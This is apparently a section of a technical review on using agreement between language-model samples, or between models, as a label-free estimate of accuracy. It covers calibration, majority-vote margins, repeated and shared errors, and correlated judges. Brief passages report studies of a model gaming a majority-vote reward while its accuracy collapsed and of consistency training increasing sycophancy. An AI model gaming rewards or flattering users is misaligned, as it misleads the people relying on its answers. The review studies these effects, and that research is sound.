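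Agreement matches accuracy only on average. On some images the classifiers agreed more often than they were right, and on others less often, so their agreement does not give the chance that a particular answer is correct. Nakkiran and Bansal also note that the broader pattern behind their result breaks down for ensembles, where many classifiers vote, because a vote selects the most likely answer instead of drawing one at random. A language model's majority answer is also chosen by this kind of vote.

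Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two networks' disagreement rate can be close to their error rate even when they share the same training data. They trained sets of 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the networks differed only in their random starting weights, the average error was 33.7 percent and two networks disagreed on 30.7 percent of images. When they differed in their training data, the error was 34.1 percent and the disagreement 35.4 percent. Two networks with an error rate of 34 percent could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 68 percent of images, so gaps of 1 to 3 points are small.

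Jiang and colleagues also proved the calibration theorem, for the combined predictions of many training runs. They note that it applies equally to two random draws from the output probabilities of a single calibrated model, as when an evaluator samples a language model twice. Their experiments are less directly relevant to that case because they compared separately trained networks. Such networks can make different mistakes because of differences in training, whereas two samples from one language model share every weight.

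The theorem also has an approximate version, in which the gap between error and disagreement can never exceed a measure of calibration error that sums the miscalibration over all answers and all confidence levels. This limit is loose. In the run with different starting weights, it was 9.8 points, while the actual gap was 3. Computing the limit also requires gold labels.

### The condition is as hard to check as accuracy

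Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, shortened the proof to a few lines and argued that the result is less useful than it looks. The rate at which two draws agree is the accuracy the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, and assuming calibration means assuming that they are. In one of their examples, the right class is A 70 percent of the time, but the model gives A a probability of only 0.2. Two draws then agree 68 percent of the time, while one draw is right 38 percent of the time, and comparing draws cannot reveal this 30-point gap.

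An evaluator therefore has to check calibration on the same cases whose accuracy is in question, which requires gold labels. Kirsch and Gal conclude that one "might just as well use the labels directly". Jiang and colleagues concede this in the final version of their paper, writing that needing labels would defeat the purpose. They add that calibration can perhaps be assumed when the test data resemble the training data.

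Kirsch and Gal dispute even that. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same classes but adds images from another source. On both sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The calibration assumption is weakest when disagreement is high or the data is unfamiliar, which is when an evaluator most wants a warning about accuracy.

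The same experiments also provide some evidence for the other side, since the gap between disagreement and true error levelled off as disagreement grew, even while the calibration measures got worse. Kirsch and Gal accept that this regularity is real and that calibration does not explain it. Their objection is strongest against replacing gold labels with agreement. An evaluator could still collect a small gold sample, use it to measure how far agreement is from accuracy, and adjust for the difference.

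### Agreement-on-the-line

Another approach allows for the difference between agreement and accuracy by using labelled data from one setting to estimate accuracy in another. A hospital might have gold labels for its own patients but none for those of a second hospital. If it knew how the model's accuracy on the two groups was related, it could estimate accuracy on the second group from accuracy on the first.

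In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used agreement between models to estimate that conversion. They tested hundreds of image classifiers on more than 20 pairs of familiar and shifted datasets. For many of these dataset pairs, plotting each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the familiar data, with both on a probit scale (which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 percent), gives almost a straight line. In those cases, plotting the agreement between every two models the same way also gives a straight line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy doesn't follow a line, agreement doesn't either.

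The second line requires no gold labels. The method works as follows:

1. Collect several models, and measure how often each pair agrees on the familiar data and on the shifted data.
2. Convert these rates to the probit scale and fit a straight line.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they don't, the estimate is unreliable.
4. Measure each model's accuracy on the familiar data, using gold labels, and read off the predicted accuracy on the shifted data.

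For ImageNetV2, a newer version of the ImageNet photo benchmark, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. An accuracy of 80 percent on the original images has a probit value of 0.842. The agreement line then gives 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, or a predicted accuracy of 70.7 percent. The true accuracy line gives 68.7 percent, so the prediction is 2 points too high.

Across the eight datasets where agreement followed a line, a refined version of the method had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points. Using the raw agreement rate as the estimate gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points on the same datasets. Agreement did not follow a line on images of tumour tissue from different hospitals or on wildlife photographs from different cameras, and the method's errors there were about 5 points. The check in step 3 needs no labels from the new setting, so an evaluator would have known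 to distrust those two estimates. This is an advantage over the calibration theorem, whose condition can fail without any visible sign. But the check is empirical, and Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal.

The method also depends on gold labels in step 4. For a hospital with no labels anywhere, it offers nothing.

### Do these results hold for language models?

How closely the raw agreement rate matches true accuracy depends on the task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). With a varied enough collection of models, the line method predicted scores on four shifted question-answering datasets to within 2 to 6 percent of the true value, while the raw agreement rate was off by 23 to 27 percent. On two text-classification datasets,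 raw agreement did about as well as the line method, with errors under 3 percent. An evaluator could not have told from the agreement rates alone whether they were close to true accuracy.

When all the models came from one base model, the line method worked reliably only if each model's final layer started from different random values. Models that differed only in the order or subset of their training data agreed too much on unfamiliar data. The paper also reports that the method is unreliable for models used without fine-tuning, which is how most people now use language models.

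*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested two existing methods that estimate language models' accuracies from their answers, without labels. As in the earlier CancerGUIDE work, the estimates were better for ranking models than for measuring their accuracy. Both methods ranked the models almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracies, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 points for one method and 10 for the other. Such methods often assume that models make errors independently.

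Evidence on unfamiliar data is mixed. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that any estimate based only on the evaluated model's outputs becomes less reliable as the data shift, because the model's predictions are biased on such data. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested an agreement-based confidence score that performed well under such a shift, even though its formal guarantee no longer holds there. When the researchers calibrated the score on some languages and tested it on others, its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities. Without the guarantee, labelled test data were needed to show that the score still performed well.

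*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct work on the theorem's condition. It examines why a language model would be calibrated, starting with base models, which have only learned to predict text. Suppose that on some set of questions, a base model gives one answer 70 percent of the time, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could predict text better by shifting some probability away from those answers. Training optimizes text prediction, so if the shift is easy to learn, the model should already have made it.

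The shift is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible when it replies "Paris" straight away, but much less so when the answer depends on a page of reasoning it has yet to write. The argument also does not apply to models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards something other than predicting text. Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of the argument and partially proved the other two. In their experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated, as the argument predicts.

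Nearly all the models people evaluate today have had this further training, and many reason at length before they answer. The theory gives no reason to expect these models to be calibrated, though a particular one may be. In Ding's data, asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step actually reduced its calibration error on GPQA from 0.30 to 0.22. Even an error of 0.22 is far too large for an evaluator to treat the agreement rate as an accuracy.

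## Wrong answers that one model repeats

A badly calibrated model can give the same wrong answer to a question almost every time. Drawing more samples does not correct this, because the vote converges on the answer the model is most likely to give.

### The vote margin

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) describes each case by its *vote margin*, the probability that a sample gives the correct answer minus the probability that it gives the most common wrong answer. If a model answers a yes/no question correctly 55 percent of the time, the margin is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. With enough samples, the correct answer wins the vote if the margin is positive, and a wrong answer wins if it is negative.

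The table shows how often the majority answer to a yes/no question is correct:

| Vote margin | 1 sample | 9 samples | 101 samples | 1,001 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 65% | 83% | 99.9% | 100% |
| +0.1 | 55% | 62% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 45% | 38% | 16% | 0.1% |
| −0.3 | 35% | 17% | 0.1% | 0% |

If a model gives one wrong answer only slightly more often than the right one, the majority vote still settles on the wrong answer, but it takes more samples to do so. For example, if a model gets a question right 45 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the majority answer from 1,001 samples will almost certainly be wrong.

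The same thing happens when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose there are m possible answers, the correct answer is the most likely with probability p₁, and the runner-up has probability p₂. Li and Long show that the most common answer among b samples is then wrong with probability at most (m − 1)(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ᵇ, which shrinks exponentially as b grows. If a wrong answer is the most likely instead, the chance that the vote picks the correct one also shrinks exponentially. An answer can win with less than half of the samples. For example, a correct answer with 30 percent wins if no wrong answer has more than 20 percent.

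The accuracy of the majority answers over many cases therefore approaches the share of cases with a positive margin, and more sampling cannot raise it.

Li and Long published figures in November 2026 for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. With nine samples per problem, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4 percent of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each model, the correct answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6 percent of problems, and it never appeared on another 21 to 22 percent.

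These figures probably overstate how often the models prefer a wrong answer, because the researchers cut off every output at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed 32,768 tokens on the same problems. For four open models answering without extended reasoning, the majority answer among eight samples was wrong on only 8 to 12 percent of the problems. One of those models used 1,200 tokens on average, so a limit of 1,024 would have cut off many of its solutions.

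Harder questions have more negative margins. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer, compared with a single sample, on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 percent for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama.

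Both results are possible because voting can raise accuracy on a single question by more than it can lower it. If the correct answer loses the vote, it had less than half of the samples, so the loss is under 50 points. With four options, the correct answer can win with slightly over a quarter of the samples, for a gain of nearly 75 points. The largest loss was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gain was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama. Even where the samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama.

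Agreement is still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation by Ding, stopping once the answers reached a consensus reduced the number of samples per question from 50 to about 20, with the same error rate.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers implied one another and were wrong, they called the error a *self-consistent error*. They called any other wrong answer at temperature zero an *inconsistent error*.

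They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. For example, if self-consistent errors stay at 10 percent of questions while inconsistent errors fall from 20 percent to 5, the self-consistent share of all errors rises from a third to two thirds.

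This is bad for the proxy score described in the previous section because, as models improve, the confident errors remain and there are probably fewer inconsistent correct answers to offset them.

Tan and colleagues also tested ways to detect errors automatically. One was *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the samples are spread across the groups. If group k contains a share pₖ of the samples, the entropy is −Σpₖ ln pₖ. The restaurant question from the first section, with samples split seven, two and one, has an entropy of 0.80. If all ten samples agree, the entropy is zero.

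Semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across four models and two datasets. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, near or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. When every sample repeats the same mistake, entropy is at its minimum, so no correct answer can look more reliable.

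A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations detected self-consistent errors better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86. Adding activations from a second model raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. However, the classifier needs labelled training examples and access to a model's internals, which providers of commercial models rarely offer.

### Ding's audit

Ding's July 2026 study measured how closely agreement follows correctness on difficult questions. Fifty-three members of a graduate course ("runners" in the paper) sampled 265,000 answers to 394 questions. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

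Each runner compared two setups on the same questions: gpt-4.1-nano with gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-4.1, or gpt-4.1-mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step. For each of the twelve combinations of setup and benchmark, Ding computed the Spearman correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority answer was correct.

All twelve correlations were positive, but none was strong. They ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. One likely reason they were higher on AIME is that wrong answers can scatter much more widely among its thousand possible numbers than among GPQA's four options. On both benchmarks, the largest model, gpt-4.1, had the lowest correlation.

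Among gpt-4.1's GPQA answers with an agreement rate of at least 0.8, 48 percent were wrong (95 percent interval, 40 to 56 percent). The model's majority answers on all the GPQA questions were wrong 52 percent of the time, so keeping only the high-agreement answers barely reduced the error rate. When gpt-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, the same filter cut its error rate from 42 to 28 percent.

The model repeated many of these mistakes when a different person ran the same question with a different prompt. Ding counted a question as confidently wrong if the agreement rate was at least 0.8 and no more than 30 percent of the samples were correct. For half of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one person who ran the question, and for 28 percent of the questions it was confidently wrong for everyone who ran it. A few of these cases may be errors in the gold labels, since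 some questions seem ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer in the key.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study where the agreement on wrong answers comes from. For each question, they estimated from the other runs how often the model picked each wrong option. They simulated new runs by drawing each sample independently with those frequencies. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement found in runs with a wrong majority. In most cases, then, the model has a stable preference for a particular wrong option, and drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely.

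On AIME, the simulation reproduced 59 to 78 percent of the agreement on wrong answers. Differences between runs could account for the rest, since a model may give one wrong number more often with one runner's prompt and a different one with another's. Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment with a single protocol on five newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. In that experiment, stable preferences accounted for nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers on both benchmarks.

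Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models from Anthropic, since superseded, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Claude Opus 4.7, had an average agreement rate of 0.94, and its rate was at least 0.8 on 88 percent of the questions. Of those high-agreement answers, 36 percent were wrong. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, at 63 percent compared with 58 percent for Opus, and only 20 percent of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Sonnet's correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74, higher than any in the main study.

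The study has several weaknesses. The researchers wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. The main experiments covered one developer's models, none of them trained to reason at length. The Claude models did reason internally, but Ding could not control their temperature. With only 48 questions, a 5-point difference in accuracy is two or three answers. The study is good evidence that high agreement can go with a high error rate, but weak evidence of how high that rate is for a model released today.

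### The order of the options

Some agreement in multiple-choice tests comes from a model's preference for a position in the list. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question and picks option C nine times out of ten. Its agreement rate is 0.9, but it has only a one-in-four chance of being right. If the evaluator shuffles the options before every sample and groups the answers by content, each answer appears equally often in the long run, and the agreement rate falls towards 0.25.

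In Ding's shuffling test, the correct answers to the 48 questions were spread equally over A, B, C and D. Each model answered every question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. With shuffling, accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46 to 39 percent for gpt-4.1. With so few questions, these drops could partly be due to chance.

Both models also tended to avoid the last option, D. It was the majority answer about 15 or 16 percent of the time, regardless of which answer was placed there, compared with 25 percent for an unbiased model. Shuffling the options before every sample is an easy way to keep position bias out of the agreement rate, but it doesn't help when a model prefers a wrong answer because of its content.

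### Models that reason at length

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi used Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Comparing different models would have made this harder, since they also differ in size and training data. He tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question.

The main measure was the chance that two wrong samples on the same question give the same answer. If nₐ of the n wrong samples give answer a, this chance is Σnₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)). For example, if three of five wrong samples give the same answer and the other two differ from it and from each other, the measure is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. If all five give the same answer, it is 1.

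Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On GPQA, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. The increase also appeared in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which both modes made at least two errors, so it wasn't just a result of the reasoning models failing on different, harder questions. Both modes used the same weights and the same order of options, so position effects can't easily explain the increase either.

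Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37 percent to 14 percent on average. The reduction varied a lot between benchmarks. For the smaller model, the share fell from 80 to 17 percent on AIME, but only from 47 to 34 percent on GPQA. With reasoning on, an evaluator can therefore expect fewer wrong majority answers, but a larger share of the samples is likely to agree on each one that remains.

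Agreement was somewhat worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones when reasoning was on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC was lower with reasoning than without, at 0.81 versus 0.87 for the smaller model and 0.83 versus 0.89 for the larger one. The gap disappeared when Althoubi compared groups of different models instead of the two modes of one model. He also tried giving more weight to samples in which the model seemed more confident, but none of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark significantly improved on a plain majority vote.

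These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and eight samples give only a rough agreement rate. The results show that reasoning does not remove repeated errors, but the numbers may differ for larger models.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

Developers can also raise agreement directly by training a model with rewards for samples that match its majority answer. *TTRL* (2025), which proposed this method for unlabelled questions, reports that it increased accuracy, including for reasoning models that had already gone through extensive training.

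A model can learn from a pseudo-label that is wrong, because many of the rewards can still be right. Suppose the pseudo-label is the most common answer, and 30 percent of the samples give the same wrong answer, 10 percent give the correct answer, and 60 percent are scattered over other wrong answers. The scattered samples correctly receive no reward, so 60 percent of the rewards are right even though the pseudo-label is wrong. But if 90 percent of the samples give the same wrong answer and 10 percent are correct, every reward is wrong.

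The outcome also depends on the training method. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) trained a small model to describe products in an online shop from their pictures. The model answered each unlabelled question seven times, and Kulkarni kept the questions on which more than half of the answers agreed. One version learned to prefer answers that matched the majority over answers that didn't, and its accuracy on manually checked data rose from 75.1 to 85.7 percent. Another version learned to reproduce the majority answers, and its accuracy fell to 66.5 percent.

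The first method, unlike the second, needs both a matching and a non-matching answer to the same question. If all seven answers agree, it has no pair to learn from, so unanimous mistakes stay out of its training data. The second method trains on these mistakes. It raised accuracy to 78.5 percent with 1,000 unlabelled products, but accuracy fell again with more.

In the worst cases, a model learns to give the same answer to almost every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a training run in which a small Qwen3 model came to answer "1" nearly every time. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44 percent to 2.4 percent, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. An accuracy estimate based on self-consistency would have been nearly perfect for this model.

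*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the feedback loop behind such collapses. Rewarding a popular wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it in the next round, so its majority grows and it is rewarded even more. The paper also finds that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose much faster when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on majority answers than when it was trained on true answers.

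Some losses of accuracy are smaller. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) trained two models to name what is in a picture, using unlabelled images unlike those in standard datasets. Rewarding agreement left one model less accurate than before on five of six such image sets, and the other on all six.

Researchers have not settled when this kind of training works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether reward errors are shared across a batch of questions. Unrelated errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many questions at once, while a shared error, such as a preference for "1", builds up. Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper separated bias from sampling error, make the training more cautious on questions where the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best earlier one in 24 of 30 tests, but it targets sampling error, not bias.

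The same pattern appears outside question answering. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models with deliberately induced flaws. The training usually made models less likely to exploit loopholes in how a task is scored, but it usually increased sycophancy, measured here as confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The researchers suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between prompts or samples and strengthens behaviour that is stable.

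Any comparison of the proxy with gold labels is no longer valid once the developer trains the model on its own majority answers. Model A from the previous section had a proxy score of 0.60 and a true accuracy of 0.635. Suppose that training makes it give its majority answer every time, without changing any of those answers. Every case now passes the threshold, so the proxy score rises to 1.00. True accuracy is still 0.635, so the bias has gone from −0.035 to +0.365.

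The proxy score would be the same if training had also made Model A more accurate, so the evaluator cannot use it to tell real progress from collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) instead compares the average reward based on majority answers with the average reward based on true answers, and treats a growing gap as a sign that the model is gaining reward without becoming more accurate. This comparison requires gold labels, but usually not new ones. Each label records the correct answer to a case, not whether a particular model got it right, so the evaluator can grade the retrained model against the existing gold sample as long as those cases were not used in training.

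## Wrong answers that different models share

An evaluator who suspects that a model keeps repeating the same mistakes can ask a second model the same questions. If the two models make unrelated mistakes, they will rarely agree on a wrong answer, and the evaluator can estimate each model's accuracy from how often they agree, without any gold labels. But models often make the same mistakes, and the calculation then overestimates their accuracy.

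### Accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose three models answer yes/no questions with the same unknown accuracy a, and each makes its mistakes independently of the others. Two models agree when both are right, with probability a², or both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)². If every pair agrees on 68 percent of the questions, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.68. One solution is a = 0.80, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The other is a = 0.20, because models that are usually wrong would agree just as often, so the evaluator has to assume that the models do better than guessing.

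The method also works if the three accuracies differ. Write e₁ for the first model's error rate and g₁₂ for the rate at which the first two models agree. With independent errors, 2g₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Combining the equations for the three pairs gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

For agreement rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8, and the first model is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give accuracies of 80 and 70 percent for the second and third models.

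Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. Their method guesses the true answers, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, gives the formula behind the method. For each possible true answer, the formula multiplies together the probabilities of the answers the observers gave. This multiplication is valid only if, once the true answer is fixed, one observer's mistake gives no information about another's.

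Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if doctors apply both to two groups of people with different rates of disease. Each person has one of four results: both tests positive, both negative, only the first positive, or only the second positive. The shares of a group with each result add up to one, so each group gives three independent numbers. Two groups give six, which is also the number of unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and the rate of disease in each group.

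Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, with data from a school district and a sanatorium. The estimated false-negative rates were 3.4 and 3.1 percent, close to the 3.0 and 3.3 percent found in 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. They considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests do not obviously fit that description. They could not have tested the assumption with the skin-test results alone, because estimating the six unknowns required all six available numbers.

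*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) brought the approach to machine learning and gave the three-classifier solution used above.

### The same agreement with a lower accuracy

Now suppose that the three models share a bias toward the wrong answer on a quarter of the questions. Each model answers those questions correctly only 20 percent of the time, and the rest 80 percent of the time, as before. Within each group of questions, the models' errors are still independent, and the correct answer is yes for half the questions and no for the other half.

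Each model's accuracy is now 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. But two models still agree on 68 percent of the questions, because each follows the belief 80 percent of the time whether or not it is true.

| | Independent errors | Shared false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Two models agree | 68% | 68% |
| All three agree | 52% | 52% |
| Each model's accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 89.6% | 69.8% |
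| Accuracy when all three agree | 98.5% | 74.2% |

The evaluator can observe only the first two rows. More questions or more models of the same kind would not help distinguish the two columns, since each possible pattern of answers has the same probability in both. A statistical test for correlated errors would detect none in either case.

Platanios and colleagues explain the difficulty by counting equations. If errors can depend on one another, N models have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each model and one for each group of models that can be wrong together. Each agreement rate gives one equation, and the models' answers provide only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates. There are always N fewer equations than unknowns, so adding models does not close the gap. Three models give 4 equations for 7 unknowns, and ten models give 1,013 for 1,023.

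They get around this by picking, from all the solutions that fit the agreement rates, the one in which the errors are as independent as possible. They tested the method on classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "beverage". The estimated error rates were off by 0.5 points on average, compared with 2.8 points for three classifiers when strict independence was assumed. On a second task, which used brain scans, the method was off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. Its success depends on how dependent the errors really are. For the models with the shared false belief, it would produce the left column of the table and overestimate their accuracy by 15 points.

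Diagnostic tests make errors together for similar reasons. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, two tests may measure the same biomarker, or the results of all the tests may depend on how severe the disease is. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* states that if the errors are generally positively correlated, the analysis overestimates the tests' accuracy for both healthy and sick people. The two label-free methods in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* also overestimated the accuracy of language models.

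A statistical model can include terms for the dependence, but the data may then no longer determine a single answer (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021, *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*). *Latent Class Analysis*, which covers tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different forms of dependence lead to substantially different accuracy estimates, and that with ten or fewer tests it is typically very hard to tell which form is right. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between language models that act as judges, which it attributes to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts. This can reduce double-counting when some judges are visibly more alike than others, but it cannot reveal an error that all of them are equally prone to.

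Gold labels can. On 100 labelled questions, each model would get about 80 right in the first case and about 65 in the second.

### How often two models are wrong together

If an evaluator has enough gold labels to measure each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors, the rate of joint errors follows exactly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula:

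P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the rate that independent errors would produce. The second adds the effect of the error correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two models with the same error rate are wrong on exactly the same cases. For two models that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, the formula gives:

- 4 percent if ρ = 0
- 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 10.4 percent if ρ = 0.4
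- 20 percent if ρ = 1

The models with the shared false belief are each wrong on 35 percent of questions, and two of them are both wrong on 19 percent. Their error correlation is therefore (0.19 − 0.1225)/0.2275, or about 0.30. Correlations of that size are common among language models.

On a yes/no question, two wrong models must give the same answer. With more options, they could choose different wrong answers, and an evaluator would notice the disagreement. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Their data covered 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

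When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Part of the excess could come from some wrong options being more tempting than others. The cause makes little difference to an evaluator who uses agreement as a sign of correctness, because the models still agree on a wrong answer.

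The overlap was greater for more accurate models. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm results, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rises to 74 percent. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so they may still share fewer wrong answers in total, but comparing their answers exposes a smaller fraction of their mistakes.

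Some shared errors turn out to be mistakes in the gold labels. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but a gold label is worth checking by hand when nearly every model gives the same conflicting answer.

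### What a shared error does to the score

Grading one model against another model's answers marks the wrong answers they share as correct, and marks the graded model's right answers as incorrect wherever the other model is wrong.

Suppose two models are graded on 100 questions against an answer key from a third model, which is wrong on 20 of them. The weaker model has a true accuracy of 75 percent and is also wrong on 15 of those 20. If it gives the key's wrong answer on 60 percent of the 15, it gains 9 points. It loses 5 points on the questions that it got right and the key got wrong, so it scores 79. The stronger model has a true accuracy of 82 percent and is wrong on only 10 of the 20. If it matches the key's wrong answers at the same rate, it gains 6 points and loses 10, so it scores 78 and ranks below the weaker model.

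Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the key on the leaderboards tended to overstate the accuracy of models less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company, and to understate the accuracy of better ones. They recommend measuring this error against gold labels for each pair of judge and evaluated model.

The same arithmetic applies to Model A from the example with 2,000 cases. When other models supplied the key, the key matched 40 of A's 240 wrong answers in the high band, and A scored 0.783. If the key matched 160 of them, A would score (900 + 160)/1,200 = 0.883, and the total bias would grow from +0.148 to +0.248.

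### How many votes a panel is worth

Adding more models to the panel helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The gold label was the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The models were wrong 28 to 36 percent of the time, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

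Kohli converted this correlation into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.391, the result is 9/4.13 = 2.18, so averaging over the nine judges reduces random variation only as much as averaging over about two independent judges would. Five judges at the same correlation are equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

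All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9 percent of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99 percent. An evaluator who used only the unanimous answers as an answer key would have kept fewer than a third of the items, and 29 of those labels would have been wrong.

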